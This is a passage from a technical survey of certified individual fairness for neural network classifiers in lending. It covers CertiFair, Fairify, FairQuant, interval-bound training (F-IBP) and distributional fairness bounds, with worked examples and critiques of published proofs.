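The verifier would be too slow to run at every training step, so CertiFair trains with bounds that are faster to compute. For each training applicant, it computes a range [L, U] that contains the scores of all similar people. Its local penalty is the prediction loss at the worse end of this range, which is −log L for someone who repaid and −log(1 − U) for someone who did not. If L is 0.6 for an applicant who repaid, the penalty is 0.51, and everyone similar to that applicant would score above the approval threshold of 0.5. Like SenSR, this penalty pushes the scores of similar people towards the applicant's recorded outcome, not just towards each other.

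The global penalty starts from the largest difference between any two similar people, but then replaces it with something easier to compute:

max over similar pairs |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ max over all pairs |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B.

Passing symbolic bounds through the product network gives B. The problem is that the first inequality drops the condition that the two people are similar, so training minimises a bound on the gap between the network's lowest and highest scores across all inputs.

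Suppose network A ignores gender and gives scores from 0.10 to 0.95, depending on debts and repayment record. It is fair under the strict definition, but its penalty is at least 0.85. Network B gives every man 0.55 and every woman 0.45, so it makes opposite decisions for every man and woman who are otherwise identical. Yet its penalty can be as low as 0.10, which makes it the better network if judged by the penalty alone.

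Khedr and Shoukry prove that a network trained this way is fair if B reaches zero. But B can be zero only if the network gives every possible applicant the same score, so their result applies only to constant networks. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) similarly argue in *FairQuant* that if a robustness verifier were applied to the whole input domain, a classifier could pass only by making the same decision for everyone, which would make it practically useless.

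The global penalty can still help when its weight is small, and Khedr and Shoukry used weights between 0.005 and 0.1. At that strength, it probably discourages strong dependence on any feature, while the prediction loss preserves the network's dependence on the features that matter most for accuracy. A sensitive attribute that adds little accuracy may then lose its influence. However, the penalty treats sensitive attributes like any other feature, so any guarantee has to come from running the verifier after training.

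### What CertiFair achieved

The networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, or 30 each for the German credit data. To measure global fairness, Khedr and Shoukry divided the possible inputs into partitions, one for each combination of categorical features. They ran the verifier on every partition and reported the percentage of partitions with no unfair pairs. The table shows the results for the relaxed version. Compas is a data set for predicting reoffending, and "positive" is the share of people the network places in the positive class.

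| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Positive | Partitions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 84.55% | 20.80% | 6.40% |
| Adult | Global penalty | 82.34% | 17.40% | 100.00% |
| Adult | Local penalty | 83.81% | 21.79% | 61.92% |
| German | Ordinary | 75.30% | 79.00% | 8.64% |
| German | Global penalty | 73.00% | 72.00% | 95.06% |
| German | Local penalty | 70.00% | 83.00% | 86.41% |
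| Compas | Ordinary | 68.30% | 61.55% | 11.14% |
| Compas | Global penalty | 65.08% | 66.00% | 100.00% |
| Compas | Local penalty | 63.19% | 69.40% | 100.00% |
| Law School | Ordinary | 87.60% | 21.51% | 6.87% |
| Law School | Global penalty | 79.92% | 9.10% | 51.87% |
| Law School | Local penalty | 78.69% | 25.03% | 78.54% |

The Adult result looks strongest. The global penalty raised the certified share from 6.40% to 100% and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The network did not reach 100% by putting everyone in the low-income class, which would have given an accuracy of about 76%.

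On Law School, the same penalty raised the certified share from 6.87% to only 51.87%, while accuracy fell from 87.60% to 79.92%. The share of positive decisions dropped by more than half, as one might expect from a penalty that compresses all scores. The local penalty certified far more partitions at similar accuracy, without that drop. Khedr and Shoukry suggest the network may have been too small to satisfy both objectives.

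A larger penalty weight can also make the network useless. On the German data, with a weight of 0.01, 95.06% of partitions were certified and accuracy was 73.00%. With a weight of 0.05, every partition was certified, but accuracy fell to 66.33%, below the roughly 70% achieved by calling everyone a good credit risk.

The relaxed definition is also stricter than it looks. If ages within five years count as similar and similar people must receive the same decision, a 30-year-old must be treated like a 35-year-old, who must be treated like a 40-year-old, and so on. With all other features equal, the decision cannot depend on age. The same applies to every numerical feature with a tolerance above zero. A partition therefore passes only if the network makes the same decision for everyone in it, and a network that passes on all partitions bases its decisions on categorical features alone. The score-based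 definition of Benussi and colleagues avoids this problem because it allows a small difference at each step, and these differences can add up.

The strict definition has no such side effect, but deleting the sensitive column satisfies it perfectly, as *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) also points out. On Adult, CertiFair's global penalty reached only 97.86% under this definition, and accuracy fell from 84.55% to 82.33%.

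Khedr and Shoukry also compared local with global fairness on Adult, using networks trained with the local penalty. At a tolerance of 0.07, the verifier certified 100% of the neighbourhoods around the training data but only 57.39% of the partitions. At 0.05, the figures were 81.42% and 6.40%. The networks differed between tolerances, so these figures do not isolate the effect of tolerance. Local certificates therefore give little assurance about applicants unlike those in the data. The size of the gap also depends on the measure, because a single unfair pair makes a whole partition fail.

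### Checking finished networks

Later work has improved the final check more than the training penalty. Fairify, a tool by Biswas and Rajan, looks for two people who differ only in protected attributes but receive different decisions. It uses an SMT solver, which determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Fairify divides the input domain into partitions and, in each one, removes the neurons it can prove always output zero. On the bank-marketing networks, this removed between 76% and 96% of the neurons on average.

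If the solver still runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that were never active in 1,000 simulated inputs. These neurons might be active for other inputs, so the proof covers only the smaller network. Biswas and Rajan propose deploying that network instead of the original.

Zhang and Sun cite the Fairify experiment, which studied 25 classifiers, most of them from the data science site Kaggle, and found unfair pairs in 19. Without these steps, the solver reached an answer for only one of the networks within 30 hours, while Fairify did so for each of the 19 within 30 minutes.

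Finding one unfair pair doesn't show how common such pairs are, so FairQuant, a tool by Kim, Wang and Wang, estimates how much of the input domain is provably fair. For each part of the domain, it computes one range of scores for women and another for men. The part is fair if both ranges lie on the same side of the threshold, and every pair in it is unfair if they lie on opposite sides. If either range crosses the threshold, FairQuant splits the part in two along the feature that most affects the output and repeats the check on each half.

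In a small hiring example, applicants have an interview score from 1 to 5 and zero to five years of experience, which makes 30 pairs of otherwise identical men and women. FairQuant's first attempt to certify them is inconclusive. After a split, it certifies all 12 pairs with interview scores of 4 or 5, or 40% of the total. After a second split, it certifies the six pairs with a score of 3.

Fairify and FairQuant can give very different pictures of how fair the same network is. For one German credit network, Fairify found an unfair pair in 194 of 201 partitions, while FairQuant certified 58% of the input domain as fair. CertiFair's partition percentages could understate fairness in the same way as Fairify's count. FairQuant's percentages weight all possible inputs equally, so they do not directly show what share of real applicants the network treats fairly.

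FairQuant found unfair pairs in all 32 networks it was tested on. It took 101 seconds to check the largest, which has 10,000 hidden neurons, and certified 97.6% of the domain as fair and 2.4% as unfair, leaving none undecided. Yet it took four minutes on an Adult network with only 128 hidden neurons and left 81% undecided. The larger network used the Compas data, which have six inputs, while Adult has 13. FairQuant stops after 20 successive splits, which, if spread evenly, allows about three per input for Compas but fewer than two for Adult. The number of inputs can therefore limit verification more than the number of neurons does.

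Other tools have the same limits. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which also searches two copies of a network for unfair pairs. It can prove that none exist if it explores every path through the network, but the number of paths is its main obstacle. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) also uses a product network and takes the network's confidence into account, so it can exempt people near the decision boundary, where strictly requiring equal decisions causes the most trouble.

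When a check fails, repairing the network may take less computation than retraining it. Ma and colleagues first adjust the earlier layers by gradient descent, then use a MILP to change only the last layer, by as little as possible. The MILP has one binary variable for each person in the repair set, which determines whether everyone similar to that person receives a positive or a negative decision. The number of binary variables therefore does not grow with the number of neurons.

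Tighter bounds let the repair change the weights less. In the toy network 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, a positive decision requires an output of at least zero. Interval bounds allow h₁ and h₂ to equal 14 at once, so the repair must shrink both weights from 0.1 to about 0.036. Ma and colleagues use symbolic bounds, which track how both neurons depend on the same inputs, so the repair only has to shrink the weights to about 0.051. The largest weight that would actually work is 0.0625.

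The proof covers only the people in the repair set and those similar to them. For everyone else, Ma and colleagues measured the effect by testing. Unfairness fell by an average of 96% across the full data sets and 93% across the input space, compared with 71% and 73% for the best earlier repair method.

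## Fast interval bounds around each training example

The solver-based penalty is slow because every training step searches for the worst similar person. Wicker and colleagues avoid this search with a method called F-IBP. It draws a box around each training applicant that should contain everyone similar to that applicant, computes a range that contains every score the network could give inside the box, and penalises the width of that range. The name comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes ranges of numbers through a network layer by layer. Like the solver-based penalty, F-IBP covers only people near a training applicant, so it targets local fairness.

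### Drawing the box

The method starts from the Mahalanobis distance in the form that Wicker and colleagues use, with S inverted:

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x′)).

The distance uses the inverse of S, so a difference in a feature adds less to the distance when that feature's entry in S is large. For example, if the entry is 4 and the feature does not interact with the others, a raw difference of 2 in that feature gives a distance of 1.

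The people within distance δ of x form an ellipsoid, which is tilted if S links several features. The box theorem gives the smallest box that contains it and has its sides parallel to the feature axes. For every feature i,

xᵢ − δ√Sᵢᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ ≤ xᵢ + δ√Sᵢᵢ.

The proof derives the largest change in one feature that keeps the distance within δ. Let R be the symmetric square root of S, so that RR = S, and write the difference between two people as Rv. Their distance is then the length of v. The change in feature i is the dot product of v with row i of R, which is largest when v has length δ and points along that row. The squared length of row i is Sᵢᵢ, so the largest change is δ√Sᵢᵢ.

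The box uses only the diagonal of S, so it ignores the tilt of the ellipsoid that S defines. Suppose there are two features, a and b, S has 1s on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and δ is 0.1. The box then lets each feature move up or down by 0.1. Someone who is 0.1 higher in a and 0.1 lower in b is inside the box, but their distance from the original person is 0.32, which exceeds the similarity limit δ. If the score is a − b, it can change by up to 0.2 within the box but by at most 0.063 within distance δ.

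### Passing the box through the network

F-IBP describes each range by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. A negative weight reverses the direction in which an input moves the sum, but the input widens the range by the same amount either way. If the activation function σ never decreases, as with ReLU, the new range runs from σ(μ′ − r′) to σ(μ′ + r′). The next layer starts from the centre and radius of that range.

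The last step is the softmax, which turns one final sum per class into probabilities. If the sum for class j lies between Lⱼ and Uⱼ, the lowest possible probability for class i is at least

e^(Lᵢ) / (e^(Lᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ e^(Uⱼ)),

and swapping L and U gives the upper limit. The certificate for the person is the width of the widest probability range, and training adds α times this width to the prediction loss.

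The softmax step can also add slack. If there are two classes and both sums lie between −0.2 and 0.2, the computed range for each probability is 0.40 to 0.60. But if the two sums are always equal, the real probability stays at 0.50.

An interval pass multiplies by two matrices per layer, W and |W|, instead of one, so the bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes. Including the ordinary pass for the prediction loss, an F-IBP update takes about three pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with 11 for SenSR with ten search steps.

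Standard software can compute the gradient automatically. The width at each layer depends on the widths before it, so the penalty affects the weights of every layer. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) uses a similar penalty to make networks easier to include in a MILP. The MILP needs a limit on how large each neuron's sum can get, and narrower intervals provide smaller limits. Training with F-IBP might therefore also speed up a later check with an exact solver.

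### An example by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

f(a, b) = max(0, a + b) − max(0, a − b),

and a person at a = 1, b = 0. Each feature may move by 0.1 in either direction.

1. Both hidden sums have centre 1 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so they lie between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
3. The output weights are 1 and −1. The output therefore has centre 1 − 1 = 0 and radius 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

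The interval method gives the range [−0.4, 0.4], and the certificate is the width of that range, 0.8. But both neurons are active throughout the box, so the output is (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which ranges only over [−0.2, 0.2]. The true violation is the largest change from the person's own score of 0, which is 0.2, so the certificate is four times the true violation.

The excess has the same two causes as in the earlier toy network. Treating the two neurons as independent doubles the range, and using the full width of the range doubles the certificate again. The bank could instead take the larger distance from the person's actual score to either end of the range, which is 0.4 here. This distance also bounds the violation, and training already computes the actual score. However, the full width also bounds the difference in score between any two people in the box, including two who are both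 similar to the person at its centre.

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) attribute the lost information to taking absolute values before multiplying the layers. For a network without activation functions, the exact range depends on |W₂W₁|. Interval arithmetic uses |W₂||W₁| instead, so positive and negative terms can no longer cancel. In the example, W₂W₁ is (0, 2) and |W₂||W₁| is (2, 2). Interval arithmetic therefore handles feature b correctly but widens the interval for feature a, which has no effect on the output.

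They prove that the two calculations agree in a two-layer linear network exactly when all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. In a ReLU network with a single output score, the same condition would mean that the score could only rise or only fall as a given feature increases. That may suit debt, but not age if the youngest and oldest applicants both repaid less often than those in between.

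### How training tightens the bound

In the example, the four weights that connect the features to the hidden neurons all have size 1. Each adds 0.2 to the width of the output range, so the penalty shrinks all four with equal strength. The prediction loss counteracts this only if shrinking a weight makes predictions worse.

Shrinking the two weights on a together tightens the bound without changing the predictions inside the box, because the weights' effects cancel. If both fall from 1 to 0.2, each hidden neuron lies between 0.08 and 0.32, and the certificate drops from 0.8 to 0.48, while the output is still 2b.

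If b helps to predict repayment, however, the prediction loss discourages shrinking the weights on b. A stronger penalty may still reduce both weights to 0.5, which changes the output from 2b to b. The true violation then halves to 0.1, and the certificate is 0.28.

Mao and colleagues measure tightness as the exact width of the output range divided by the width that interval arithmetic gives. In the example, shrinking the weights on a raises tightness from 0.5 to 0.83. In a linear network with random starting weights and one hidden layer of 500 neurons, tightness is about 0.056. For 256 neurons, the layer width in the main experiments of Wicker and colleagues, the same formula gives about 0.08, and ReLU makes this about 1.4 times larger. Tightness falls with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues also prove that interval training raises tightness in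 linear networks under certain conditions on the weights and their gradients. Computer-checked versions of their proofs exist.

Their experiments show the same effect in ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The goal was robustness, so no small change to the pixels should alter the predicted class. In the table, the radius is the largest change to each pixel value, and "certified" is the share of test images with a correct prediction and a proof that it is robust. Adversarial training is the image counterpart of SenSR because it trains on the worst changes that a gradient search finds. SABR also searches for a bad change but then passes a small box around it through the network.

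| Training | Radius | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Interval | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| Interval | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Interval training makes the bounds almost exact at the larger radius, but accuracy is 27 percentage points lower than with adversarial training. At the smaller radius, SABR has much looser bounds than interval training and still certifies more images, so very tight intervals are unnecessary if a stronger verifier checks the network afterwards. SABR needs that verifier because its small box leaves out some of the permitted changes, so its training loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

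In these experiments, doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network raised certified accuracy slightly in most cases, while adding layers beyond seven worsened results on the training images. F-IBP's own certificates rise with width.

### More features make the box looser

The box also fits less well as the number of features grows. If all features count equally and do not interact, similar people form a ball, and the box is the cube around it. The ball fills 79% of the cube with two features but only 0.25% with ten. Wicker and colleagues derive this decline, confirm it by simulation, and warn that the penalty could become too strict when there are many features.

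Comparing volumes overstates the problem, though, because the certificate depends on how much the score varies over the cube. If the score is a weighted sum of n features, its largest change over the cube is at most √n times its largest change over the ball. That penalty can be substantial, but it grows far more slowly than an exponential.

No such limit applies to a tilted ellipsoid. As the example with a − b showed, the score may depend on a combination of features that hardly differs between similar people, but the box lets each feature vary separately. Benussi and colleagues' solver-based method avoids this error by rotating the features first.

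### Who is inside the box

The box theorem needs a matrix S that has an inverse. In their experiments, however, Wicker and colleagues use the learned distance from SenSR, and they define its S as the projection that removes the sensitive direction. A projection of this kind has no inverse. For the loan example, where the sensitive direction is (0.8, −0.6) for career break and weekly hours,

S = [ 0.36 0.48 ]
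  [ 0.48 0.64 ].

The determinant is 0.36 × 0.64 − 0.48² = 0, so the formula for the distance, as printed, is undefined.

The distance Yurochkin and colleagues designed for SenSR uses S without inverting it, so similar people can differ along the sensitive direction by as much as the valid feature ranges allow. The box, however, is always bounded. In the example its half-widths are 0.6δ and 0.8δ, or 0.012 and 0.016 at the radius of 0.02 in Wicker and colleagues' standard set-up. A woman who differs from a man by (0.8, −0.6) is at distance 0 from him but far outside his box, so the certificate doesn't limit the difference between their scores.

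The box also reverses the purpose of the distance, because it gives the features that best predict gender the least room to vary. If the sensitive direction a has length 1, the half-width for feature i is δ√(1 − aᵢ²), which shrinks as aᵢ grows in magnitude. If the projection also removes the gender column, that column's half-width is zero, so gender cannot change within the box.

Adding a tiny amount to the diagonal of S would make it invertible, so the theorem would hold. But differences along the sensitive direction would then count so heavily that two people could hardly differ in that direction and still be considered similar, whereas SenSR is designed to ignore such differences.

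With either distance, the interval calculation still proves that nobody inside the box gets a score that differs from the applicant's by more than the certificate. But the guarantee covers only small changes in the features, so it may not cover the comparisons that matter for fairness. No half-width can exceed δ, because the diagonal entries of a projection are at most 1. If marital status is a column of 0s and 1s, a box with a half-width of 0.02 in that column, centered on one applicant, cannot include both "husband" and "wife". These limits follow from the printed formulas, and code that built the box from a different matrix would produce a different certificate.

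Enlarging the box would make the bound very loose. Suppose similar people may differ by 1 along the sensitive direction, enough to include the woman, and by 0.1 at right angles to it. A box with sides parallel to the features then needs half-widths of 0.86 and 0.68. If a neuron adds 0.6 times the career break to 0.8 times the weekly hours, its output doesn't change along the sensitive direction, so its true radius is 0.1. Interval arithmetic on this box gives it a radius of 1.06.

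Rotating the features would solve this problem with little extra computation. The box can have one side along the sensitive direction, and the rotation can be multiplied into the first layer's weights before the method takes their absolute values. The neuron's radius is then exactly 0.1. F-IBP as published doesn't include this step.

### Why loose bounds can train better

Interval arithmetic is the loosest of the common bounding methods, but replacing it with a tighter one may not improve F-IBP. Research on robust image classifiers has repeatedly found that training with tighter bounds gives worse results. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) used several kinds of bounds to train the same network to recognise handwritten digits. They measured each method's tightness by how many images it could certify, across a range of radii, on a normally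 trained network.

| Bound used in training | Tightness | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The tighter methods replace each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, and track how neurons depend on the same inputs. In principle, they should do at least as well in training, because Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one method is always tighter than another, the best network for the tighter method certifies at least as many images, but gradient descent evidently fails to find that network.

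They give two reasons, both of them problems that interval bounds avoid. First, some of the tighter bounds jump when a weight changes slightly, and the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. CROWN, for example, chooses between two lower lines for a neuron whose sum may be positive or negative. When the sum can range from −1 to 1, a tiny change in its limits can switch the lower line from 0 to the sum itself, which lowers the line by 1 at one end. Second, some bounds depend on the weights in a complicated, nonlinear way, so a gradient is useful only for very small steps.

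This supports using intervals in F-IBP only indirectly, because the robustness experiments minimise the worst prediction loss for an image, whereas F-IBP minimises the width of a range of scores. The result also applies only to training. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), researchers generally prefer intervals for training and tighter methods for the final exact check. The same division would suit fairness, with F-IBP used for training and a tighter method used to recompute the certificates afterwards.

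*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses the optimisation problem by smoothing the loss with random noise. With smoothing, training with tighter bounds outperforms the best earlier methods in many settings when the network architecture is the same. The paradox therefore seems to come at least partly from the optimisation, and better training methods may weaken it.

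### What intervals cannot prove

Interval arithmetic has some limits that better training cannot remove. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves this for points on a line that alternate between two classes. For any ReLU network that classifies three such points, there is a valid robustness requirement that interval arithmetic cannot prove. For networks with one hidden layer, the limit applies even if the regions to certify are well separated. If the points are 2 apart and each needs a certified radius of 0.5, interval arithmetic cannot certify any such network on all the points once there are nine or more.

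In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) study which piecewise linear functions a network can compute while its bounds stay exact. For functions of one input, interval bounds can be exact whenever the function only rises or only falls, but not for every function that falls and then rises.

With several inputs, even the tightest method that treats neurons one at a time fails to give exact bounds for a function as simple as the larger of two numbers. Suppose a score equals the larger of two household incomes, x and y, each between 0 and 1. A network can compute it as y + max(0, x − y). Interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 2, although the score never exceeds 1.

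These results matter less for fairness than they may seem to, because they concern exact bounds or complete sets of proofs, while a bank may accept a looser bound, such as a certificate of 0.02 when the true violation is 0.01. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function, some finite ReLU network approximates it with interval bounds as close to exact as desired, but it does not guarantee that this network is small or that training will find it.

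*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that bounds computed by considering several neurons together can also fail to be exact. They can become exact if one adds suitable neurons to the network or splits the input region into parts, as FairQuant does when its intervals are inconclusive.

### Interval training in 2025 and 2026

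*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bounds as the core of all recent leading methods for certified training. Many of these methods, including SABR, now combine interval bounds with a gradient search.

The size of the newer methods' advantage over plain interval training is less certain. *CTBENCH* (2024) retuned the main methods in a common framework. For handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, the share of images certified with plain interval training rose from a published 97.95% to 98.26%, close to the best result of 98.52%.

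Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared each method across the whole trade-off between accuracy and certified accuracy, trying 300 settings per method on each benchmark. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the combined methods SABR and MTL-IBP were best. At 8/255, the differences between methods were modest, and plain interval training was among the best when accuracy had priority. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

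Kaulen and colleagues also found that published results were too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose their settings on the test images. In their experiments, choosing settings on separate validation images always gave worse trade-offs. Wicker and colleagues did use validation data, but for their base models they tuned only the learning rate.

Networks trained with plain interval bounds did better when they spent longer on the ordinary loss before weight shifted to the bound, and in some cases when the radius was larger in training than in testing. The same changes may improve F-IBP and would be easy to try, though they may work differently on tables of personal data.

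Larger and more modern networks are harder to bound. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, notes that methods of this kind have long worked for only a few architectures, and only recent work has extended them to activation functions other than ReLU. The small, fully connected networks in fairness research are among the easiest cases for interval bounds.

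## Bounds that cover shifted populations

An F-IBP certificate covers the applicants in the data and people similar to them. A bank that starts lending in another region, or keeps lending through a recession, also needs a bound for applicants it has not yet seen. Wicker and colleagues address this by bounding distributional individual fairness, which limits the average violation in every population near the observed one. Yurochkin and colleagues had already trained networks with this goal, but without certificates. The idea behind the new bound is sound, but the published way of computing it can return a value below the true worst case. A different calculation avoids this with little extra computation.

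### The worst population within reach

Let P₀ be the observed population and I(x) the violation around person x at similarity radius δ. A network satisfies distributional individual fairness if

average of I(x) over P ≤ ε for every population P with W(P₀, P) ≤ γ.

The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest value of (average of sᵖ)^(1/p) over all ways of turning one population into the other, where s is the distance each person moves. With p = 1, moving every applicant by 0.1 gives 0.1, and so does moving one applicant in ten by 1. With p = 2, moving everyone by 0.1 still gives 0.1, but moving one in ten by 1 gives 0.32. A larger p increases the distance when the change is concentrated on a few people, so the ball contains fewer populations. Wicker and colleagues allow any positive whole number p. The examples below use p = 1.

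Categorical features help illustrate the size of γ. If each occupation has its own column of 0s and 1s, changing someone's occupation moves their data point a distance of √2, or about 1.41. A ball with γ = 0.1 then includes populations in which up to 7% of applicants have changed occupation, if nothing else about them has changed.

The violation depends on people's features and on the network, not on who repays, so a certificate still holds if the same kinds of applicants start to default more often, although the network may become less accurate. The certificate assumes a fixed fair distance. If a bank learned that distance from data in which career breaks strongly predicted gender, and the link later weakens, the certificate remains true, but the distance may no longer identify the right applicants to compare.

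### Enlarging the boxes within a shared budget

Nobody knows the true population, so Wicker and colleagues start from n observed applicants with a weight of 1/n each. The worst shift moves applicant i by a vector vᵢ:

maximise (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ + vᵢ), subject to (1/n) Σ ‖vᵢ‖ᵖ ≤ γᵖ.

This problem is NP-hard even for a single applicant. The method therefore ignores the direction of each move and keeps only its length sᵢ. Let B(x, r) be the width of the score range that interval arithmetic gives for the box of radius r around x. The new problem is

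maximise (1/n) Σ B(xᵢ, δ + sᵢ), subject to sᵢ ≥ 0 and (1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ ≤ γᵖ.

The search over populations has become a decision about how far to enlarge each applicant's box. The argument for soundness has four steps.

1. An applicant who moves by s ends up within s of the starting point.
2. Anyone similar to the moved applicant is within δ of them, and so within δ + s of the starting point.
3. The box of radius δ + s contains both people, so B(x, δ + s) is at least as large as the difference between their scores.
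4. This holds for every applicant, so the largest possible average of B is at least the largest possible average violation.

The third step needs the full width of the score range. The tighter local bound is measured from the applicant's own score, and it is not enough because the moved applicant is no longer at the centre of the box.

The fourth step must find the budget assignment that gives the largest mean width, because any assignment with a smaller mean understates the bound. Suppose δ = 0.02, γ = 0.1, and there are two applicants, whose widths grow by 0.5 and 2 per unit of radius. Splitting the budget evenly gives widths of 0.06 and 0.24, with a mean of 0.15. Assigning it all to the second applicant gives widths of 0.01 and 0.44, with a mean of 0.225.

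The enlarged boxes also loosen the bound in a new way. Suppose the score is 0.2 times income plus a constant, and two people are similar if their incomes differ by at most 0.02. The violation is then 0.004 for everyone, in any population. But the enlarged boxes contain people with different incomes, and the bound includes the legitimate differences between their scores. At γ = 0.1 the bound is 2 × 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.048, twelve times the true value. This effect may partly explain why, on a network with two layers of 16 neurons, Wicker and colleagues saw the gap between their upper and lower bounds grow to almost a factor of ten as γ rose from 0.01 to 0.2.

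### Training with U-DIF and L-DIF

U-DIF adds the upper bound to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + α × largest average of B(xᵢ, δ + sᵢ).

At γ = 0, no box can grow, so the penalty equals F-IBP's. With a larger γ, the penalty also covers people unlike anyone in the data. In the earlier example of a network that depends on gender only for people with debts above €200,000, U-DIF can detect this dependence if the budget is large enough for some boxes to reach such debts.

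L-DIF replaces the upper bound with a lower bound found by a search. The search starts by moving applicants randomly within the budget. For each moved applicant, an attack searches for the similar person whose score differs most. Gradient ascent then moves the applicants to where the attack finds larger violations, and a projection step can bring the moves back within the budget. The penalty is the average violation at the end of the search.

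A lower bound can be useful in training even though it proves nothing about fairness. Wicker and colleagues give one reason, which is that the upper bound may be uninformative at the start of training and hard to reduce. Suppose a sigmoid produces the score, and interval arithmetic puts its input between −10 and 10. The upper bound is then 0.9999, and narrowing the input range by 0.1 at each end lowers it by only 0.00001. If the input lies between −1 and 1, the same narrowing lowers the bound by 0.04. Gradient descent makes little progress when the penalty barely changes with the weights. The attack compares actual scores, so it can provide a useful gradient even when the upper bound is close to 1.

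L-DIF also barely penalizes legitimate differences. In the income example, its penalty is 0.004 for every value of γ, while U-DIF's penalty is 0.048, which pushes the network to rely less on income.

Similar training has worked on image classifiers. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) describes fine-tuning existing networks against approximate worst-case shifts. Fine-tuning made the networks more robust to shifted populations without making them less robust to small changes in single images.

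Like any gradient search, L-DIF can miss unfair treatment where the slope is zero, so any guarantee requires computing an upper bound on the trained network.

### Where the optimiser can stop too low

That upper bound is a certificate only if the optimiser finds the best assignment of the budget. Wicker and colleagues argue that it will, because each applicant's bound B grows with the radius. Any function of one number that only rises is quasi-convex, meaning it never rises and then falls. They cite results showing that subgradient methods, a form of gradient descent for functions with kinks, reach the global optimum of a quasi-convex function if it does not change too abruptly.

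The counterexamples and the repair that follow, up to the discussion of the published convergence check, are this reference's own analysis.

The argument works for one applicant but not for a sum over several. For local steps to find a maximum reliably, the function should be quasi-concave, meaning that any point between two assignments scores at least as well as the worse of the two. Increasing functions of one number have this property, but a sum of such functions may not.

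Suppose there are two applicants, and each one's bound is 0 until that applicant has moved by 1, when it jumps to 1. With γ = 0.5, the two moves can add up to at most 1. Moving one applicant by 1 gives the maximum mean bound, 0.5, while moving both by 0.5 gives a mean of 0. At that even split the slope is zero in every direction, so an optimiser that starts there returns 0.

The same happens without a jump if the bound stays at 0 up to a distance of 0.9 and then rises steadily to 1 at a distance of 1, which satisfies the continuity condition. Real networks can behave this way too. For the earlier network f(t) = 0.5 + 0.4 · max(0, t − 2), the interval width around an applicant at t = 0 stays at zero until the box reaches t = 2.

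A larger sample does not help. With 1,000 such applicants, moving 500 of them by 1 gives a mean of 0.5, but moving all of them by 0.5 still gives a mean of 0.

The risk that local steps miss the maximum depends on the shape of B. If each applicant's bound rises quickly and then levels off, the sum is concave when p = 1, and local steps find the maximum. Networks with poor certificates probably have bounds of this shape, because their bounds are soon close to the ceiling of 1. After fairness training, the bounds start near zero and may rise slowly at first, which makes the maximum harder to find. Wicker and colleagues mention that branch and bound, the kind of search an exact solver uses, would find the maximum without any continuity condition but would take longer.

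### Applicants who move only in part

A second gap remains even if the optimiser works perfectly. If the sample is a single applicant with the same jump and γ = 0.5, that applicant can move by at most 0.5, so the optimisation gives 0. But one record in a sample stands for many people in the population. If half of them move by 1 and the rest don't move, the average distance moved and the average violation are both 0.5. That population lies inside the ball, so a certificate of 0 is wrong.

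The optimisation misses this population because it moves each applicant as a whole. Wicker and colleagues state this assumption in their appendix, where the shifted population also consists of n equally weighted points. They then give a more general proof meant to remove it. For each applicant, let rᵢ be the furthest that any part of their weight moves. They show that the Wasserstein distance is at most (Σ rᵢᵖ)^(1/p), and conclude that this upper bound stays within the budget γ whenever the distance does. This does not follow, because the distance can be below γ while the upper bound is above it. In the example, the distance is 0.5 and r is 1.

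This gap is small when there are many applicants. Because all applicants share one budget, there is a worst-case population that splits at most one applicant between two places. Moving that applicant entirely to the nearer place uses less of the budget and lowers the average by at most 1/n. For 1,000 applicants, ignoring partial moves therefore changes the maximum by at most 0.001. An optimiser that fails to find the maximum can cause a much larger error.

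### A bound that always holds

Both problems disappear if movement has a price instead of a budget. For any price λ ≥ 0,

worst average violation ≤ λγᵖ + (1/n) Σ max over s ≥ 0 of [B(xᵢ, δ + s) − λsᵖ].

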